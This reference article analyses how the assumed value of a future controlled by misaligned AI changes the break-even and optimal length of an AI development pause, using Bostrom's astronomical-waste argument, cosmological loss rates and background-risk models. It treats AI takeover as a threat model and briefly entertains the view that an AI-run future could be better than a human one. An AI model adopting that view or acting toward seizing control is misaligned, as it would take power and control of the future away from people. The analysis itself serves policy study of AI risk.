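# How the value of a misaligned AI future changes the case for an AI pause

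## What does an AI pause trade off, seen from the far future?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or sharp slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. Most proposals aim to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making such systems do what their makers intend. A system is misaligned if its goals go against those intentions. Most people who call for a pause fear that misaligned AI, once capable enough, would seize effectively all power. Such an AI takeover might kill the people alive at the time, or leave them alive with no say in what happens next.

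Proposals to pause or slow AI differ a good deal in how long they would last. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cited by Nick Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, with no end date. Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible, then an international deal to go slowly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says he thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but does want the industry to slow down.

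Much of this disagreement is about China, or how hard alignment will turn out to be. But a pause also trades time for a lower chance of disaster, which raises the question of how much delay a given cut in risk is worth. People who care about the whole future of intelligent life have usually answered that it is worth almost any delay. That answer goes back to Bostrom's short 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste".

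### Bostrom's argument

The paper begins with the observation that every star within reach is burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use, for instance to support people living good lives. Nobody notices the loss, but those lives do not happen while the fuel burns unused.

Bostrom roughly estimated how many potential lives are lost when settling space is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has perhaps 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs something like 10¹⁷ or fewer. At those rates, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential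 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should prioritize reducing existential risk over speeding up technology. Existential risk is the risk of an event that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life, or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Delaying space settlement loses an enormous number of lives, but only a tiny share of those possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether loses all of them. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

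The following reconstruction of that figure is this reference's own. If the usable resources last a billion years and are lost at a constant rate, a ten-million-year wait forfeits one per cent of the total. That equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. If the resources last several billion years, the tolerable delay is longer.

*Astronomical waste*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, gets to much the same place by another route. The universe is roughly ten billion years old, so one should not expect its usable value to decay by more than about one part in ten billion a year. A decade of delay then costs a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over the same decade costs a thousandth, on average, which is a million times as much. These are loose estimates, but either could be wrong by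 a factor of a hundred and the comparison would survive. (The entry also warns about the name. Many writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never settling space at all, where Bostrom meant the loss from settling it late.)

Non-utilitarians can also accept the argument. Someone who values friendship or noble character as well as happiness will reach the same conclusion, provided they think that the value of good lives adds up and that a life does not matter less because it comes later.

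### From astronomical waste to delaying AI

Bostrom later turned the conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Applying the rule to AI also requires assuming that advanced AI poses an existential risk and that delay lowers this risk by giving researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to write and enforce rules.

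If we grant both, the case for delay looks overwhelming. At Bostrom's exchange rate, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth a delay of 100,000 years, so a ten-year pause that achieved this would gain 10,000 times what it loses (this reference's own arithmetic). The argument requires only that the risk exists and that waiting reduces it a little, not that AI will probably end in disaster.

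A pause could also harm people alive today. If advanced AI would bring cures for disease and ageing, some people whom those cures would have saved will die during the delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. In the long-term case for delay, these deaths count, but they are few compared with 10²³ or more future lives.

So the argument for a pause can hold even if the risk of an AI takeover is low, the pause reduces it only slightly, and the pause is long. But it depends on the assumption that a takeover would lose more or less all of the future's value, which people who make the argument seldom defend at length.

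### Extinction and replacement

The assumption is reasonable for an asteroid. An impact large enough to end all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, and perhaps nothing able to do so would evolve again.

A misaligned AI capable enough to overpower humanity would presumably also be capable enough to build power stations, factories and spacecraft. It might well go on to use the stars that Bostrom was counting. Humans would have lost control of the future, and possibly their lives, but there would still be a civilisation of some kind. That civilisation might contain a great many minds with lives worth living. It might also contain nothing that feels anything, in which case the stars would be as wasted as if nobody had used them. Working out which is more likely would take a long, separate argument.

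A takeover that killed eight billion people would still be the worst event in human history. But the long-term case for delay rests on a much larger number, 10²³, and anyone who makes that case has to say how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy.

The definition of existential risk can't settle the matter, even though people routinely list AI takeover as one. An AI civilisation would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a takeover need not destroy such life even if every human died. It would then be an existential catastrophe only if it drastically cut the potential of that life. Whether it did so would depend on how good the AI's future would be, which is the question in dispute.

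*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. In one of its examples, a superintelligent AI creates a nearly worthless future but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas. The opposite case would be an AI civilisation with no humans in it that is as good as the one humans would have built.

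The definition of existential risk sets no threshold for a drastic cut, so it doesn't settle whether a future worth 40 per cent of what it might have been counts as one. Bostrom saw this difficulty, and wrote that the concept is most useful when the likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad, and less useful when they spread out in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the view that they fall into two such groups Dichotomy, and rejects it.

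The paper also shows how Maxipok can go wrong without that picture. Suppose that forming a strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would also lock in some authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours the government because it lowers existential risk. Yet the government is the worse choice, because the future is worth 95 per cent of its full value for certain with it and 99 per cent on average without it. Making the same comparison for AI takeover requires an estimate of how much value would be left, and the label "existential catastrophe" does not help much with that.

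### The retained fraction

Here, an aligned future means a long-run future in which advanced AI does what the people directing it intend. A misaligned future means a long-run future controlled by AI systems whose goals go against their makers' intentions. The retained fraction, *f*, is the value of the misaligned future divided by the value of the aligned one, which is set at 1.

If *f* is 0, a misaligned future is worth no more than an empty universe, and Bostrom's argument applies to AI just as it does to asteroids. If *f* is 0.3, a takeover loses 70 per cent of the value at stake. If *f* is 1, a takeover loses no long-run value, however dreadful the transition. The fraction can also fall below zero, if the AI's civilisation contains more suffering than happiness, or rise above one, if it turns out better than what people would have made. A pause that prevents a takeover gains the difference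 in value between the two futures, 1 − *f*.

The relevant comparison is between a misaligned future and the aligned future that a successful pause would deliver. Comparing a misaligned future with an empty universe would make it look too good, especially if it contained a trillion contented minds. Comparing it with the best possible future would make it look too bad, because an aligned future may fall well short of that too. Alignment only means that AI does what the people in charge intend, and they may intend something cruel or merely dull. Suppose an aligned future would achieve a tenth of the possible value and a misaligned one a twentieth. The misaligned future would then waste 95 per cent of the possible value, but *f*, its value as a fraction of the aligned future's, would still be 0.5. Someone can therefore think very poorly of what AI systems would do with the universe and still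 put *f* high, if they think almost as poorly of what humans would do with it.

The fraction *f* also depends on what one counts as valuable. On the total utilitarian view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. An AI's well-being therefore counts as much as a human's, and *f* could be high in a future without humans. On the narrow person-affecting view relevant here, only the interests of people who already exist count in the decision. Bostrom adopts this view in the 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal view, which also considers the interests of everyone who might come to exist, for later work.

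### Risk and the cost of waiting

Misalignment risk, *p*, is the probability that launching advanced AI leads to a misaligned future. A pause lowers this risk by some amount, Δ*p*. If the risk falls from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, Δ*p* is five percentage points. Bostrom concedes that advanced AI may arrive through a series of gradual advances rather than a single launch, but he expects the main considerations to still apply.

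But delay has two downsides. The resource loss rate, *c*, is the share of the future's value lost with each year of waiting, as distant galaxies drift out of reach and nearer stars burn unused. Bostrom's figure of ten million years includes only this loss. Background risk, *b*, is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, ends civilisation during the wait.

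These quantities determine two pause lengths. The break-even pause is the longest pause that is no worse than not pausing, for a given total reduction in risk. The optimal pause has the highest expected value, and it is shorter. Suppose a fifty-year pause halves the risk, with nearly all of the reduction in the first fifteen years. The full fifty years may well be better than no pause, but stopping soon after year fifteen may be better than both. The go-ahead rate is the yearly fall in misalignment risk below which another year of waiting is no longer worth it.

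Actual delays are tiny on this scale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Other research continued during the delay, and Lifland estimates that the postponement pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

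## How much does the fraction matter if waiting only shrinks the resources within reach?

Suppose the only downside of a pause is that some galaxies become unreachable. No other catastrophe strikes during the pause, and it matters only how much good the future contains, not when it begins. Bostrom makes the same assumptions. The effect of the retained fraction *f* on the break-even pause then follows from a few lines of algebra. The derivation, tables and worked examples are this reference's own.

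### The formula

Take first a launch with no pause before it. With probability 1 − *p* the future is aligned and worth 1. With probability *p* it is misaligned and worth *f*. The expected value is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

*V*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *f* = 1 − *p*(1 − *f*)

The expected value is the value of an aligned future minus the chance of a misaligned one multiplied by the share of value it would lose, 1 − *f*. If the risk is 20 per cent and *f* is 0.3, the expected value is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.86.

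Now suppose that everyone waits *T* years before launching. Research during the pause cuts the risk by Δ*p*, so the expected value rises to *V*(*p* − Δ*p*). But each year of waiting also costs a share *c* of the resources, which leaves 1 − *cT* of them at launch. An aligned civilisation and a misaligned one would both have to make do with what remains, so the whole expected value shrinks by that factor. The pause breaks even when

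(1 − *cT*) × *V*(*p* − Δ*p*) = *V*(*p*)

or, rearranged,

*cT* = 1 − *V*(*p*) / *V*(*p* − Δ*p*)

The left side is the share of resources lost to waiting. The right side is the gain from the lower risk, as a share of the expected value after the cut. Writing out *V* turns the right side into Δ*p*(1 − *f*) divided by 1 − (*p* − Δ*p*)(1 − *f*). When the risk is small, that divisor is close to 1, and

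*T* ≈ Δ*p*(1 − *f*) / *c*

So the break-even pause is proportional to the cut in risk and to the share of value that a takeover would destroy, and inversely proportional to the yearly loss.

In the example, cutting the risk from 20 to 15 per cent raises the expected value from 0.86 to 0.895, a gain of 3.9 per cent of the new value. If *c* is a billionth, the break-even pause is 39 million years, where the short formula gives 35 million. The short formula gives too low a figure when *f* is below 1, and the error is large when the risk is high, because there is then little expected value to lose by waiting. If *p* is 90 per cent and *f* is 0, a one-point cut raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.11, and the exact break-even pause is 91 million years, where the short formula gives 10 million.

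The algebra assumes that value is proportional to resources, which may make a pause look worse than it is. Bostrom mentions diversity as a good that might grow more slowly as the population gets larger, so someone who cares a lot about diversity would value the last few galaxies less than the first few. The algebra also assumes that a pause doesn't change *f*, though extra years of research could change what a misaligned AI would want as well as how likely one is.

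### How fast do the resources shrink?

Bostrom's exchange rate implies a *c* of about one billionth per year, or somewhat less, since he wrote "over 10 million years". He didn't calculate the exchange rate from cosmology, though.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, got a lower figure, one part in ten billion, from the age of the universe alone. If the universe had been losing, say, a thousandth of its usable value every year, almost nothing would be left. This is an argument about what to expect before looking at the evidence, and it can't rule out that losses have recently sped up. The EA Forum wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, which takes the figure from Christiano's 2013 blog post of the same name, adds that the universe does seem to be expanding and burning down slowly enough to fit the estimate. People still cite the figure in forum arguments about speeding up or delaying AI.

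A direct calculation gives about twice Christiano's figure. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), starts from the expansion of space. Distant groups of galaxies are moving apart, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today can therefore only ever reach galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It holds some 20 billion galaxies, and nothing anyone does from now on can affect anything outside it.

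The edge of the region moves about one light year closer for every year of waiting. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, and volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord's figure is about one part in 5 billion. Astronomers call the edge the event horizon, and Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both place it at a redshift of about 1.8. (Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light.) Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a small patch of sky, are already beyond it.

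In absolute terms, waiting puts about three galaxies out of reach each year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that only the relative loss matters, though he acknowledges that the absolute loss might seem to call for haste. The formula supports his argument because the gain from reducing risk is also a share of the whole, so a bigger universe increases that gain and the loss from waiting by the same factor. At Ord's rate, it takes 50 million years to lose one per cent. About 20 per cent would be lost after a billion years and about 80 per cent after ten billion, so the linear loss assumed in *cT* eventually becomes inaccurate, but only for pauses far longer than any in the tables below.

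The speed of future spacecraft makes little difference to *c*. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at full light speed. But a delay would put nearly the same share of that smaller amount out of reach. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light.

Stars also burn fuel while everyone waits, which is the loss that Bostrom's paper opens with. How much this adds to *c* depends on engineering that nobody has done. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can radiate 5.7 per cent of its mass. Ord argues that if a future civilisation could get energy from ordinary matter in some such way, the starlight it had missed would be insignificant. If it could use only starlight, *c* would be somewhat higher, but small stars burn for trillions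 of years and new ones will keep forming for at least a trillion.

A civilisation that mainly wanted to run computations might choose to wait. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the same fuel would power many more computations in the cold universe of several hundred billion years from now. Ord treats this gain as an upper limit, since hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures. But if the estimate is roughly right, such a civilisation would lose only the galaxies that move out of reach during a pause, because it was not going to use the rest for a very long time.

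The standard model could also be wrong. It assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density, and the measurements Ord cites agree with this to within about 10 per cent. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on the galaxies within reach, and we would lose less by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger over time, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation would have less time. Even then, the loss from each year of delay could be small. If the end were ten billion years away, a year's wait would use up one ten-billionth of the remaining time.

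The estimates of *c* range from one part in ten billion to one part in a billion. This tenfold difference won't matter much here.

Ethical assumptions could raise *c* far more than cosmological ones can. Discounting value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay adds that percentage to *c*. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but a fixed yearly rate would have to be extremely low for his conclusion to hold. At 0.1 per cent a year, *c* is a million times his figure, and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing everything justifies a wait of only ten years. The same rate makes a life ten thousand years from now count for about 1/22,000 of a life today. Few people who care about the long-term future would accept that, so the rest of this section leaves discounting out.

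### Break-even pauses for different fractions

The first table gives the break-even pause when waiting lowers the misalignment risk by one percentage point. It uses the short formula, so the pauses would be longer than those shown if the initial risk were high.

| Retained fraction *f* | Break-even pause if *c* is 1 in a billion (Bostrom) | Break-even pause if *c* is 1 in 5 billion (Ord) |
|---|---|---|
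| 0 | 10 million years | 50 million years |
| 0.2 | 8 million years | 40 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years | 25 million years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years | 500,000 years |

The fraction of value that an AI takeover would destroy hardly matters for any pause that people might actually attempt. Someone who thinks takeover would destroy everything of value and someone who thinks it would destroy a tenth should still agree that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a pause of ten years, or even a thousand. The fraction would matter a good deal to someone choosing between a pause of one million years and one of ten million.

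The second table fixes the pause at ten years. At Bostrom's rate, a pause that long loses one hundred-millionth of the future, and the table gives the smallest cut in risk that makes up for that loss.

| Retained fraction *f* | Smallest cut in risk that justifies ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 80 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1 million |

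Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause on risk anywhere near this precisely. In practice, anyone who thinks that ten more years of alignment research would noticeably lower the risk already expects a large enough reduction to justify the pause, even if *f* is 0.99.

A ten-year pause that cuts the risk by one percentage point would fail only if *f* were within about one millionth of 1, or above it. The gain from the pause is 0.01 × (1 − *f*), and only then is it smaller than the one hundred-millionth lost by waiting. A pause that did much less good would fail over a wider range of *f*. If it lasted fifty years and cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would fail if *f* exceeded 0.9995.

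It's hard to see what evidence could show that *f* lies inside windows this narrow. For *f* to fall there, AI systems that had seized power against their makers' wishes would have to produce a future almost exactly as valuable as the aligned one. Someone who says that *f* is "about 1" presumably means a wider range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. At 0.8, a ten-year pause that cuts the risk by one point gains 200,000 times as much value as it loses, while at 1.2 the same cut in risk does harm.

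The tables give break-even pauses, and the optimal pause would be shorter. When the risk is small, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than *c*/(1 − *f*). That threshold is one in a billion when *f* is 0 and one in 100 million when *f* is 0.9. A government that followed this rule would keep waiting until alignment research had almost stopped producing results, which might take centuries. Hardly anyone wants to wait that long, and one good reason not to is that other catastrophes could happen in the meantime.

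The loss from waiting is also so small here that almost any lasting side effect of a pause would outweigh it. Ord points out that a year's delay is worth it if it improves what civilisation does in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. This applies whoever ends up in control, so even if *f* is exactly 1 and cutting the risk gains nothing, a pause could be worthwhile if it made both futures very slightly better. It could just as easily make them worse. If the treaty behind a pause left governments a little more authoritarian, and this made the future one millionth less valuable, the loss would be as large as that from a thousand years of delay at Bostrom's rate.

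### Fractions below zero

A misaligned future could be worse than an empty universe, which would make *f* negative and strengthen the case for a pause. If *f* is −1, the misaligned future is as bad as the aligned one is good. Avoiding it then gains twice as much as when *f* is 0, because doing so prevents the harm and also secures the good of the aligned future. The break-even pause for a one-percentage-point cut in risk doubles to 20 million years, and a ten-year pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by only one in 200 million.

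*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives some reason to take negative values of *f* seriously. It argues that most of the expected harm in the long-run future plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. It also suggests that uncontrolled AI might settle space, and that this may be worse on average than settlement by humans or their descendants. But being worse than human settlement only requires an *f* below 1, so this does not show that *f* is negative.

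If *f* is negative and the risk *p* is high enough, the expected value of launching is below zero. This happens once *p* passes 50 per cent if *f* is −1, or about 9 per cent if *f* is −10. There is then no break-even pause, because losing galaxies is a benefit when whatever would fill them is, on average, bad. Any pause is better than launching straight away, even one with no alignment research. Never launching is better still, provided that a future without advanced AI has a value of at least zero.

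### Fractions above one

If *f* is above 1, the AI's civilisation would be better than one directed by people, and preventing it loses value. At an *f* of 1.5, a one-point cut in misalignment risk lowers the expected value by half a percentage point. The short formula then gives a break-even pause of minus five million years, which means that a total utilitarian who was certain of this *f* should be willing to wait five million years to make misalignment one point *more* likely.

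Few people would act on such an alarming recommendation, but it shows what someone with this view should object to in a pause. Ten years of delay would lose only one hundred-millionth of the future, while the one-point cut in risk would lose 500,000 times as much. On this view, a pause would do serious damage if it succeeded and almost none if researchers made no progress on alignment.

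## How much does it matter if other catastrophes can strike during the wait?

A civilisation that faces a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction every year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, so it can hardly plan to wait ten million. The yearly loss from this background risk is a million times Bostrom's resource loss rate, and it shortens break-even pauses from millions of years to decades or centuries. When break-even pauses are that short, the retained fraction *f* starts to matter for pauses that people might actually attempt.

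### Binder's model

Binder (2021) built what Bostrom describes as a minimalist model of the choice. Humanity faces a yearly chance *b* of extinction while it waits, and it can launch a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and faces no further danger. If the system is misaligned, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so nothing that people enjoy or suffer before the launch counts.

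In Bostrom's terminology, background risk is a "state risk", which builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. A launch is a "step risk", which people take once, no matter when they launch.

The chance of success after a wait of *t* years is

*e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

The first factor is the chance that nothing else has destroyed civilisation by then, and the second is the chance that the system is aligned. Another year of waiting reduces the first factor by the proportion *b*, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of alignment grows by a larger proportion. If alignment is 80 per cent likely and *b* is 0.1 per cent, research has to raise the chance of alignment by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

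So humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system remains, unless background risk falls towards zero. A constant risk makes extinction certain in the long run, and launching with any chance of success is better than that. Even a wait that makes AI safer can be too long. Suppose research would one day make AI perfectly safe, but a launch today would have an 80 per cent chance of success. At a *b* of 0.1 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving the wait drops below 80 per cent after 223 years, so waiting any longer than that would be worse than launching today.

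Binder then assumed that research cuts the misalignment risk by a constant proportion *k* each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *b*/(*k* + *b*). If *k* is 10 per cent, this threshold is about 1 per cent when *b* is 0.1 per cent, and nearly 5 per cent when *b* is 0.5 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

Governments might accept more risk than that. A government that fears nuclear attack cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it puts its own *b* at 1 per cent a year, it should launch AI at a risk of 9 per cent. Binder concluded from this that publishing a new safety technique could make extinction more likely, if the technique lowers the risk enough for such a government to launch but not enough to make launching worthwhile for humanity as a whole.

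### Adding the retained fraction

Binder assumes a misaligned future is worth nothing, so the model covers only the case where *f* is 0. This report adds the extension to other values of *f* and the figures calculated from it.

With *V* = 1 − *p*(1 − *f*) as before, a launch after *t* years has an expected value of *e*^(−*bt*) × *V*. One more year of waiting loses *bV*, the value of the launch times the chance that a catastrophe prevents it. The same year gains 1 − *f* for each unit by which the misalignment risk falls. The two are equal when the risk is falling at

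*bV* / (1 − *f*)

which is the go-ahead rate. (Lost galaxies add about a millionth of *b* to the cost of waiting, so they drop out.)

A higher *f* raises the go-ahead rate for two reasons. It reduces the gain from preventing a takeover, and it makes a launch more valuable, so a plague that strikes before launch destroys more value. On this view, even a misaligned AI provides limited insurance against an extinction that would leave the stars unused.

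The table uses a *b* of 0.1 per cent and an initial misalignment risk of 20 per cent. The last column is for a pause that halves this risk to 10 per cent.

| Retained fraction *f* | Value of launching now | Go-ahead rate (percentage points a year) | Break-even pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 288 years |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 118 years |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 91 years |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 54 years |
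| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | about 10 | 1 year |

If lost galaxies were the only downside of waiting, the same cut in risk would justify a wait of 111 million years at *f* = 0. Once other catastrophes are counted, it justifies only 118 years. People who put *f* at 0 and people who put it at 0.5 can still both support a fifty-year pause that halves the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.9 should reject anything over ten years.

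People who disagree about *f* are more likely to disagree about a pause if it reduces the risk of misaligned AI only slightly. Consider a ten-year pause that cuts this risk from 20 to 19 per cent. If no other catastrophe could strike, the pause would be worthwhile unless *f* was within about a millionth of 1. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it stops being worthwhile once *f* exceeds 0.16. Showing that a pause would reduce the risk a little is therefore no longer enough to justify it.

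### How long to wait

The optimal pause depends on how the risk falls over time. Binder's assumption of a constant proportion *k* gives a simple answer. Launch is best once the misalignment risk reaches

*b* / ((*k* + *b*)(1 − *f*))

and the wait until then is

*T* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*k* + *b*)(1 − *f*) / *b*]

where *p* is the risk at the start. If the expression inside the logarithm is below 1, the risk is already low enough and the best pause is none at all. The next table keeps the 20 per cent initial risk and the 0.1 per cent background risk, and sets *k* at 10 per cent. Its last column gives the break-even pause when the risk falls in this way.

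| Retained fraction *f* | Misalignment risk at launch | Optimal pause | Break-even pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30 years | 223 years |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 28 years | 174 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 23 years | 105 years |
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 7 years | 16 years |
| above 0.95 | 20% | none | none |

If a takeover would destroy half of the future's value instead of all of it, the optimal pause is only about seven years shorter. Misalignment risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so it halves about every seven years. Someone who thinks a takeover would destroy half as much value can accept twice the risk at launch, and so can launch seven years earlier. Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.75 takes off another seven years, as does raising it from 0.75 to 0.875, because the length of the pause depends on the logarithm of 1 − *f*, the share destroyed. Moderate disagreements about *f* therefore hardly change the optimal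 pause, but it soon falls to zero as *f* approaches 1.

The break-even pause shortens much faster, roughly in proportion to 1 − *f*. It is also a strange target. In the 223-year pause, research removes almost all of the misalignment risk in the first fifty years. Humanity then spends over 170 years exposed to other catastrophes for almost no benefit, and the losses from that exposure cancel everything gained earlier.

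As *f* rises, the optimal pause shortens slowly, but its benefit shrinks quickly. At *f* = 0, waiting thirty years raises the expected value from 0.80 to 0.96. At *f* = 0.9, waiting seven years raises it from 0.980 to 0.983. The second pause is about a quarter as long but adds only about a fiftieth as much value. Someone who puts *f* at 0.9 may therefore agree that a few years' pause is right and still be unwilling to give up much for it.

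The figure of 10 per cent a year is only an illustration, and the speed of research matters a good deal. If the risk falls by 20 per cent a year, the optimal pause at *f* = 0 is about 18 years. If it falls by 2 per cent a year, the pause is 72 years, and at half a per cent it is back down to 36, because so little improves while the background risk builds up. (Bostrom's 2026 timing model, which counts the deaths of people alive today, also favours short waits when progress is either very fast or very slow.)

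McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects the risk to fall in something closer to a straight line. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. He admits that both figures are very uncertain. At a *b* of 0.1 per cent, one point a year exceeds the go-ahead rate as long as *f* is below about 0.9, so it is better to keep waiting until research has removed all the risk it can.

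Progress could also come in a burst. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. If the risk drops from 20 to 10 per cent in two years, and after that by only 0.05 points a year, everyone whose *f* is between 0 and 0.98 should pause for exactly two years. People who disagree greatly about what a misaligned AI would do with the universe could therefore still want the same pause, if they agree about when research will slow down.

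### How large is the background risk?

Figures of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year rest mostly on one book, Ord's *The Precipice*. Over a century, the book puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural disasters together. McAleese adds these state risks up to about 0.003 per cent a year, and argues that humanity could therefore delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

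New technologies other than AI contribute far more. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance this century, unforeseen man-made risks another 1 in 30, and other man-made risks 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into about 8 per cent a century, or roughly 0.09 per cent a year if spread evenly. The top of the range therefore depends almost entirely on a judgement about engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks. Someone who thinks that judgement is about ten times too pessimistic would end up near the bottom of the range.

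The evidence behind these numbers is very uneven. Humans have survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from them in any one century can't be very high. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, and the technologies that account for most of the total risk barely exist yet. *The Precipice* offers considered guesses about them. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, asks whether Ord implies more precision than he should, and points out that the real risk could be orders of magnitude lower. The risks also change over time. According to *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024), climate risk is falling, nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and Covid exposed weak institutions but sped up vaccine development.

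An error of this size matters as much as a large disagreement about *f*. The next table shows the optimal pause for different background risks. The misalignment risk again starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Background risk a year | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.9 | No pause if *f* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 65 years | 58 years | 42 years | 0.9985 |
| 0.01% | 53 years | 46 years | 30 years | 0.995 |
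| 0.1% | 30 years | 23 years | 7 years | 0.95 |
| 1% | 8 years | 1 year | none | 0.55 |

Dividing the background risk *b* by ten adds about 23 years to the pause, the same as lowering one's estimate of *f* from 0.9 to 0. Someone who is confident that *f* is 0.5 but doesn't know whether *b* is 0.01 or 0.1 per cent should therefore put more effort into estimating *b* than into refining *f*.

Only the danger that a launch would remove belongs in *b*. Binder and McAleese both suppose that aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risks. If it removed only half of them, the expected loss from waiting would be half as large. McAleese also points out that governments could slow other dangerous technologies, or invest in defences against them, during an AI pause. If that worked, *b* would be closer to the 0.003 per cent that comes from state risks, and the case for a long pause would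 be much stronger.

On the other hand, *b* may rise just when a pause is most likely. A pause leaves existing AI systems in use, and Bostrom warns about systems a little short of superintelligence. They could help people make new bioweapons or run huge swarms of drones, and could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes the danger of waiting in a model of the last stage of AI development, which lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI. Part of the risk comes from training stronger models and part from keeping the current ones in use. A pause stops only the first. Pausing for a month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of keeping current models in use for that month. A twelve-month pause at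 the very start, with research computers switched to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. But by month 16, an extra month's pause at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than good, because the current models are already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any stage only adds to the time people are exposed to risk from current models. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the dates are not forecasts, but the model shows that a pause can come too late or last too long.

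### Catastrophes that leave something behind

So far, a background catastrophe has left a universe worth nothing. A nuclear war might instead leave survivors who rebuild, and who launch their own AI a few centuries later. If the catastrophe leaves a value of *x*, waiting risks only the difference between *V* and *x*, and the go-ahead rate becomes

*b*(*V* − *x*) / (1 − *f*)

With the 20 per cent misalignment risk and a *b* of 0.1 per cent, an *x* of 0.5 lowers the go-ahead rate from 0.08 to 0.03 points a year at *f* = 0, and from 0.98 to 0.48 at *f* = 0.9. If *x* is 0.8 and *f* is 0, the rate is zero because the war would be no worse for the long-term future than launching AI today, so the chance of a war is no reason to hurry.

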